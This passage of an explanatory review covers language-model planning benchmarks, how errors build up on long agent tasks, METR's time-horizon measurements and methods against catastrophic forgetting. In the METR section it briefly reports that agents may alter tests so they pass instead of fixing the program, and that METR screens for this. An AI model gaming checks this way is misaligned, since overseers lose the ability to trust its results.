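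In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from an agent that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later extended the theorem to agents that cannot see everything and to less general agents.

The theorem counts against the claim that an AI system can reach many long-term goals without a model of the world. It cannot show that a particular language model reaches such goals. It also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan, since the information might be present only in how it tends to choose actions. The theorem does imply that no agent can reliably reach long-term goals in an environment whose workings cannot be learned.

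### Blocksworld and its disguised version

Language models did poorly on early planning tests. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that neither GPT-3 nor its successor InstructGPT could solve a single Blocksworld problem with five blocks. GPT-4 also failed most of the Blocksworld tasks in *PlanBench* (2022), a standard set of planning tests from the same line of work. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the problems by replacing the names of the actions and relations with other words, so "attack" might stand for "pick up". The problems are logically unchanged, and a conventional planning program solves them just as easily.

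In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but such models still did very poorly on the disguised ones. This is good evidence that they relied on familiar words. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 247 of 600 disguised problems when given one example. The planning program Fast Downward solved all 600, taking about a quarter of a second each, compared with 82 seconds for o1-preview.

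PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, which limits how well they can measure stronger models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) therefore tests models on 360 newly generated problems in eight areas, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The planning programs used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem.

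| System | Problems solved with ordinary names | With random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a leading planning program | 234 | 234 |

The claim that language models cannot solve planning problems is therefore out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recalled some methods, because its written reasoning often identified four of the eight areas despite the random names. In the four areas it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with ordinary ones, so recall cannot explain most of its success.

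The scores are weaker evidence about how the models plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the towers, a method that needs no look-ahead. It solved 16 Rovers problems to Scorpion Maidu's 31, and 15 Sokoban problems to its 22. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes in which a careless push can make the goal unreachable. Conventional programs also need far less computing power, and Corrêa and colleagues say they keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

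### A corridor with one box

A Sokoban test seems to contradict these results. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (January 2026) reduced the puzzle to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and one box in between, so the only sensible plan is to keep moving towards the goal. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and GPT-oss 120B on corridors of 5 to 100 squares, and performance consistently declined when a solution needed more than about 25 moves. They suggest that the models have a fundamental limit on planning ahead.

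The corridor task hardly tests planning, because there are no alternatives to compare. The model has to count the squares in a text drawing and then write exactly that many moves, and one extra "right" makes the answer wrong. Monti and colleagues suggest that the decline may come from small counting errors that add up as the corridor gets longer. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 could produce valid plans of several hundred steps, and one of 1,729, when the problem named every object and connection. The corridor results are therefore better evidence of unreliable counting than of a 25-move limit on planning.

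### Committing too early

A model can get the rules and the counting right and still choose a bad first step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning makes this likely. In their analysis, a reasoning model scores each possible action a in the current state s as û(s, a) and takes the action with the highest score. If the score reflects only how good the next step looks, the model will put B on C in the Blocksworld example.

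They prove that for any such score and any amount of loss, there is an environment where this policy loses at least that much. Keeping several candidate sequences instead of one does not solve the problem, because the right sequence may score too badly at the start to be kept. But in some environments where every policy of this kind earns nothing, looking one step further ahead finds the best course of action.

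In one set of experiments, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions by following links between facts. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of links grew, but more slowly when the system simulated what would follow each choice. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the forced step was wrong but tempting.

The proposed remedy, FLARE, simulates possible futures, uses the outcomes to revise the estimated value of the first action, takes only that action and then plans again. With FLARE, the small Llama model often outperformed GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step. FLARE adds a component around the model and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

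The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on the score measuring only short-term value. If û(s, a) measured the eventual outcome, choosing the action with the highest score would be the best policy. The Leela network shows that a single pass can produce a choice that depends on later moves. A chain of thought can also contain look-ahead, for example "if I put B on C, A will be stuck underneath". Wang and colleagues are right that fluent reasoning does not guarantee look-ahead, but they have not shown that a model trained to write long chains of thought is incapable of it.

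### Pairing a model with a checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who helped create PlanBench, proposed a different division of labour, which he calls LLM-Modulo. A language model generates a plan, and an external program checks it against a formal description of the problem. If the plan fails, the program returns the error to the model, which generates another plan. Any plan that passes is valid if the description is correct.

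Suppose a model that has learned nothing about the path-star task picks one of five paths at random. With a checker and ten independent attempts, it finds the right path 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 0.89. But if a problem has ten such choices in a row, there are almost 10 million combinations, and ten random attempts will almost certainly fail. A checker can therefore make a planner reliable only if the model suggests correct plans often enough.

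Monti and colleagues cite an earlier test on ordinary Sokoban puzzles, in which o1-preview solved 10–12% by itself and about 43% in an LLM-Modulo system. In their own corridor puzzles, they let the models call a conventional planning program, so the model only had to describe the corridor formally. This improved results only modestly, which they take as a sign of limits in the architecture. A likelier explanation is that the models miscount the squares and so give the planner the wrong corridor to solve.

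Corrêa and colleagues' results weaken Kambhampati's original reason for the proposal, that language models cannot plan by themselves. A checker is still needed, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve almost a third of the problems. Corrêa and colleagues also consider it promising to combine language models, which can work from ordinary language and incomplete instructions, with conventional planners, which can guarantee their results.

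Planning outside puzzles is usually difficult because no complete description of the problem exists. For example, nobody has written down every state of a travel company's payment system or every effect of changing it. The company can let its coding agent try each step on a copy of the system and run tests there, but the tests check the plan only partially. If none of them covers refunds on old bookings, a plan that breaks those refunds will still pass.

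## Long tasks and the accumulation of errors

A good plan is not enough for a long task, because the agent also has to carry out every step. Yann LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that this defeats any system that writes one token after another. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

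However small e is, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could solve the problem.

The formula also applies to an agent's steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time and the 1,000-step task about 37%.

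The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that long tasks are out of reach. An agent's success rate falls to 50% after 69 steps if it makes one error per 100 steps, and after 693 steps if it makes one per 1,000, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets it complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. To show that long tasks are impossible, LeCun would also need to explain why e cannot keep falling. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and never corrected.

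### Repair, uneven difficulty and drift

Suppose the travel company's coding agent breaks something in one edit out of 100, but its tests reveal nine in ten of these mistakes and the agent then corrects them. Only one edit in 1,000 then leaves lasting damage, so the agent completes a 100-edit job 90% of the time instead of 37%. The improvement comes entirely from the tests. This assumes that the corrections are right and come in time. If the agent has already emailed the wrong refund to 5,000 customers, a test that fails afterwards is little help.

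The result also changes if the error rate varies between tasks. An agent might make no errors on half of its tasks and err in 2% of steps on the other half, perhaps because those use an unfamiliar programming language. Its average error rate would still be 1%, but it would complete 57% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% expected if every task had a 1% error rate. It would complete about half of 1,000-step tasks, while the formula predicts almost none.

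Errors that depend on one another can make matters worse. *Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models a chain of thought as a process in which each step multiplies the existing error by some factor and adds a little noise. Over 50 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks an error to about half a percent of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it 117 times as large. When the factor is 1.1, making individual steps more accurate achieves little, since even a tenfold cut in the noise's variance adds at most 12 steps to the longest chain that stays on course.

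Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning has a maximum useful length depends on their assumption that the factor is typically above 1 on complex tasks. Their system, Halo, shows how to get around this limit. It estimates the model's uncertainty from how widely its attention is spread. When the accumulated uncertainty passes a threshold, Halo has the model summarise its progress, deletes the earlier reasoning and continues from the summary. They report a success rate of 76.4% on RULER, a test of work with long texts, three times that of a rival method.

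### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplied

Failures on long tasks can come from a bad plan or from bad execution of a good one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested execution alone by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The models had a list of words paired with numbers. At each turn they were given some of the words and had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

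Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because a model was more likely to make a mistake when its context window contained its own earlier mistakes. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text, because text full of errors usually continues with more of them. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned in writing before each answer largely avoided it. LeCun's formula therefore overestimates the accuracy of models whose mistakes lead to more mistakes.

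*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, and giving them the solution method did not prevent the failure.

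Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the largest puzzles tested how much text a model could output. At about seven tokens per move, a full solution for 15 disks takes about 230,000 tokens, but the models were allowed only 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models could solve the 15-disk puzzle. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

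Output limits explain only part of the collapse. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already broken down by about ten disks, which take 1,023 moves and fit easily within the limit. Apple counted a solution as correct only if every move was right. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time and the 13-disk puzzle about once in 3,600 attempts, so the score can collapse while the error rate per move stays the same, as with the 20-token commands.

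The clearest counterexample to LeCun's conclusion uses the same puzzle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produced one move, and the model received the solution method and the current position but no history, so it never saw an earlier mistake. The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other.

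A model that gets one move in 500 wrong, independently each time, has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. But if the model votes repeatedly on each move and an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, a wrong answer wins only about once in 124 million moves, so the whole solution is correct about 99% of the time. In the actual run, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, and the system finished without an error. A few moves needed many more rounds, which suggests that the errors on those moves were not independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding answers that showed signs of confusion.

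The experiment shows that a system can be far more reliable than the model inside it. It isn't evidence of planning, because people supplied the method, and a few lines of ordinary code could have made the same moves. The result also depends on the task dividing into small steps, each with one right answer and a position that fits into a short prompt. Replacing the travel company's payment system does not divide this way, because an early choice can cause problems weeks later that voting would not reveal.

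### How METR measures long tasks

The number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. Solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi at one move per second would take a person 12 days, yet no single move is hard. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it defined an AI model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In an accompanying post of the same title and year, METR explained that it measures length because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

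METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the probability of success,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

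where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is not the time that the agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
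| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours or more |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Claude Opus 4.5 come from an update that METR (2026) published in January, when it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, so the last two figures are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

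In the January update, the horizon's doubling time was about 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The pace depends partly on the choice of tasks. With the older collection, METR had found doubling times of 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, and the published data were not enough to check whether it did.

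METR is also running out of long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reported that when Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. New tests take time to build and run. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September, and used five tasks.

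On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest results. The new collection adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

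### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

METR's data make it possible to test a version of LeCun's formula. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If an agent's 50% horizon is h, its success rate on a task of length t is then

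p = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>.

If h is the task length at which a system succeeds 50% of the time, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length t = h × log<sub>2</sub>(1.25), or about 0.32h. It succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of length h/69 or shorter.

The published 80% horizons are shorter than this predicts. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the table below use METR's older task collection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the GPT-5 figures from METR's report on the model.

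| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | Published 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 hours or more | About 5 hours or more | About 4 hours |

METR's range for the 289-minute figure was wide, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and the bottom of that range would give a prediction of 35 minutes, not far from the published 27. But the errors for all three models are in the same direction.

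The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been about 50% on every task, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only about one task in 64. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore depended on which task it received. Trying again would not help much with tasks it always fails, but more training in the missing skill might.

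Measuring difficulty by human time may also contribute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, so raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fall near the top of this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small difference in ability can change the horizon by many minutes. Broken tasks and incorrect human times would also make an agent look less reliable on short tasks than it is.

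Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take a person 289 minutes, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 27 minutes or less. Such a wide gap between the two horizons is a problem for anyone who needs reliability, but it also counts against the idea that errors inevitably overwhelm long tasks. METR's curve, drawn through those two points, predicts that Claude Opus 4.5 would still complete 20% of tasks that take a person 52 hours. Ord's model predicts that its success rate would fall to 20% at 11 hours. METR had too few tasks of that length to check which prediction is more accurate.

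The failure rate has also fallen from one model to the next, while LeCun's argument assumes that it does not. Under Ord's model, the rise in the 50% horizon from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 means that the chance of failure per minute of human work fell by more than four fifths in nine months.

### Whether longer horizons show planning

METR requires the parts of a task to be connected, so it does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical example is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An agent needs to remember what it has tried and recover from mistakes to do this well, but it could succeed by reacting to each new error, without planning.

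Planning matters most when an early mistake has serious consequences or a resource is scarce, and METR's original collection contained few such tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program can score all of METR's tasks, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance about AI progress. That goes too far, because a model that can finish a five-hour debugging task has an ability that earlier models lacked. His criticism is stronger if the question is whether the agents plan. A more direct test of planning would compare tasks of equal length and make an early mistake hard to undo in half of them.

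When scoring is automatic, an agent might also cheat by altering the tests so that they pass instead of repairing the program. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for this, and in January it removed or rewrote some tasks that were easy to exploit. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests.

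Much of the recent progress may be limited to work that a program can check. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research institute Epoch AI, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The institute cautions that the acceleration may be weaker where answers are harder to verify.

METR's spending test is closer to an open-ended project. It uses a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each further 1% improvement takes a person roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, and most of that time goes into ideas that fail. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about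 1.5%.

The contest's organiser thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable but many were not very original. The best agents were cheaper than people at small budgets, but people became the better value as budgets grew, at a point no higher than $3,300. The test was hard because the agents started from a program that experts had already improved dozens of times. METR also calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that an agent's advantage on short, well-defined tasks may not carry over to a long search for something new.

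### Results from real work

Employees' ordinary work is messier than benchmark tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its general capabilities index.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports success rates that OpenAI published for its own researchers' use of coding agents. The share of tasks the agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

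In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post from 21 November, Ramez Naam reads the company's data much less favourably. He estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for unclear requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google's agents is about nine minutes. Forecasts that extrapolate METR's trend from general capability scores are 33 times as high for OpenAI and 41 times as high for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than such forecasts predicted.

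The rapid progress that OpenAI reports and the slow progress that Naam sees can both be real. A METR-style curve through OpenAI's two figures for March, with each range of task lengths placed at its geometric midpoint, crosses 50% success at about 51 minutes and 80% at about 13 minutes. The same calculation with the latest figures gives 133 minutes and 16 minutes. By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew to more than two and a half times its March length, while the 80% horizon grew by about a quarter.

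Two points are too few to determine a curve, and the 80% values are guesses about tasks much shorter than those in the data. OpenAI also warns that its employees may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if employees handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

Naam's comparison exaggerates the gap between benchmarks and real work in one respect, because its larger number is an extrapolation. METR measured an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Much of that difference may come from counting human time differently. METR's task lengths are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day, and by one estimate that Naam cites, an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. An agent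 with fixed weights also starts each task as a newcomer, unless its scaffold gives it notes from earlier work.

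## Why neural networks forget, and methods for updating their weights

A developer could let the travel company's agent change its weights after every job, so that it gradually became familiar with the company's work. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities that training on new material can cause. For example, an agent might get worse at Python after learning the company's refund rules.

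Every learner has to balance stability (keeping what it knows) against plasticity (the ability to learn new things). A network with frozen weights is perfectly stable but learns nothing, while one that changes its weights a lot after every example learns and forgets quickly. Whether AI systems can learn continually depends on how far better training can ease this trade-off.

### A network with two weights

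A network with two inputs, two weights and the output w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> is enough to show the problem. In task A, the input (1, 0) should give 1, and in task B, the input (1, 1) should give 0. With the weights (1, 0), the network gets A right but outputs 1 for B.

Now suppose the network trains only on B. Both of B's inputs are 1, so training lowers both weights by the same amount until they add up to 0, at (0.5, −0.5). The network now gets B right, but its answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although nothing in the new data contradicted the old answer.

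The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks, so the network has enough capacity for both. Training on B missed them because it used only the error on B, and so it stopped at (0.5, −0.5), the closest point to the start that solves B. The failure comes from training on the tasks one after the other, not from the architecture.

Replay, also called rehearsal, corrects this forgetting by mixing old material into the new training. In the table, the network trains on each task in turn until it gets that task right.

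| After training on | Weights | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A again | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B again | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A again | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| B again | (0.875, −0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

Each round halves the damage to A, and after the tenth session on B the answer to A is 0.999. Pretraining mostly avoids forgetting for the same reason, because the training text is shuffled and examples of grammar, geography and Python recur throughout. An agent's experience, however, arrives in order, and last month's jobs are not repeated.

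Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other digits and then to add two, and it forgot how to add one as it learned to add two. People also confuse old material with new, but they seldom lose the old material so completely. According to *A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference*, forgetting in networks resembles retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury, more than it resembles ordinary human forgetting.

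### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming unable to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting could not lower its score. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network without hidden layers achieves.

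Continual backpropagation, a variation on ordinary training, is the remedy. It repeatedly gives new random weights to a small share of the units that contribute least, so the network always has some fresh units to learn with. Networks trained this way kept learning with the same architecture as those trained the ordinary way, which counts against the view that neural networks inevitably become rigid. Co-author Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has long wanted AI research to concentrate on systems that learn continually. But these networks were tiny compared with language models and had no pretraining, so the remedy may not work for a chatbot.

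### Rehearsing old material and protecting old weights

Replay is the oldest defence against forgetting and still one of the most effective, but the amount of training grows quickly as tasks accumulate. If the travel company's agent rehearsed every earlier job after each new one, 1,000 jobs would require about 500,000 training sessions. Rehearsing only a sample takes less training, but it still requires storing old material, and a company that adapts another firm's model usually doesn't have the text used in pretraining. The choice of sample also matters. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Cell Learning* that rehearsing the same fixed set of general text was worse than no rehearsal, because the model memorised it.

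Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, needs no old data during new training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and makes the important ones harder to move. When the network trains on task B after task A, it minimises

L(θ) = L<sub>B</sub>(θ) + (λ/2) Σ<sub>i</sub> F<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>A,i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

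L<sub>B</sub> is the error on B, θ<sub>A,i</sub> is the value of weight i after training on A, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. F<sub>i</sub>, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the network's answers on A are to weight i.

In the two-weight network, the second input is 0 in task A, so the second weight has no effect on A. F is therefore 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The penalty holds the first weight at 1, and training on B moves the second to −1, which solves both tasks without replay.

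The method works less well as tasks accumulate. Suppose that in a third task the input (0, 1) should give 1. Tasks A and B have already fixed both weights, so the network cannot learn the new task without damaging its performance on one of the old ones. When no setting of the weights solves every task, the penalty leads to a compromise, as *Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression* explains. Kirkpatrick's group taught one network several Atari games in succession, but it did not play them as well as separate networks for each game would have. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports that old tasks became harder to preserve as their number grew. Large language models have far more spare weights, but Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* that reliable estimates of F take a lot of computation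 at that size.

### Changing fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A layer with a 2,048 by 8,192 table of weights has about 16.8 million of them. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 adds the product of two thin tables, one 2,048 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192, which together have about 164,000 numbers. Training takes far fewer computing resources, and the developer can remove the adapter to get the original model back.

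A small addition can still cause a lot of forgetting, because it affects the layer's output for every input. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% when they used LoRA.

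Their own method reduced the loss to 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. It replaces one layer of the network with a memory of a million slots, of which each token reads only a tiny part. To store a fact, training changes only the slots that this fact uses unusually often. The score for slot i is

(share of current reads that go to slot i) × ln((N + 1)/(n<sub>i</sub> + 1)),

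where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and n<sub>i</sub> is the number of those batches that read the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that every batch reads scores ln(1001/1001) = 0, so general-purpose slots stay as they are. For a slot that only nine batches read, the second factor is ln(1001/10), or about 4.6. Without this weighting the model forgot more.

This result is impressive, but it concerns facts, which may be easier to confine to a few slots than a skill like debugging. It also required a model with a built-in memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes that requirement by adding memory layers to already pretrained models, and again reports little forgetting.

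### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on whose answers it learns from. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on someone else's answers, while reinforcement learning usually trains it on its own (on-policy learning). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, training dozens of models with different settings. For the same improvement on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept their old abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial losses.

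Their explanation is that most tasks have many good solutions, and a model that trains on its own attempts reaches one close to its existing behavior. They illustrate this with a small network that labels handwritten digits but only has to get odd or even right, so any even digit is a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Suppose the network initially answers 4 with probability 0.5, 8 with 0.08, 2 with 0.02 and odd digits with 0.4. Rewarding every even answer removes the odd ones and scales up the rest in proportion, to about 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03. Training the network to always answer 2 would also make it correct, but would move it much further from its starting point.

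KL divergence measures this distance. For a new distribution q and an old one p, it is the sum of q ln(q/p) over all answers. It is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, for the rewarded network and ln(1/0.02), or 3.9, for the network that always answers 2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct answers, in their old proportions, gives the smallest distance of any distribution that is always right.

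A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. Changes in the weights, even when scaled by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation, accounted for only 58% in the digit experiment. The best evidence for the explanation is that networks forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct answers closest to the network's own. Any training that keeps a network close to the original model should therefore reduce forgetting, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities.

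Reinforcement learning needs a reward. The travel company may not have one, but it may have examples, such as records of refunds that an experienced clerk handled well. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the customer's request and the clerk's solution, while the student's contains only the request. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The model learns from the clerk's example while training on text it generated itself.

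The method relies on in-context learning, since the teacher has the same weights as the student and is better only because it is given the example. On a test of software tools, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of problems by itself and all of them when given a worked solution. In the main experiment, the model learned to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine in succession, and kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each task dropped as soon as it began training on the next.

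Self-distillation also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. The model then answered 89% of questions entirely correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning, and scored 98% on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid. But self-distillation worked worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, which was too poor at in-context learning to be a good teacher. Self-distillation also takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and some forgetting remains. It had difficulty teaching models to write chains of thought if they didn't already do so.

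*iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original self-distillation method pulls the student all the way to the teacher, which favours learning over stability, and proposes a weaker pull. A theoretical analysis, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning when a model learns a single task, so any advantage should appear mainly when it learns several in sequence.

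### Models that write their own training material

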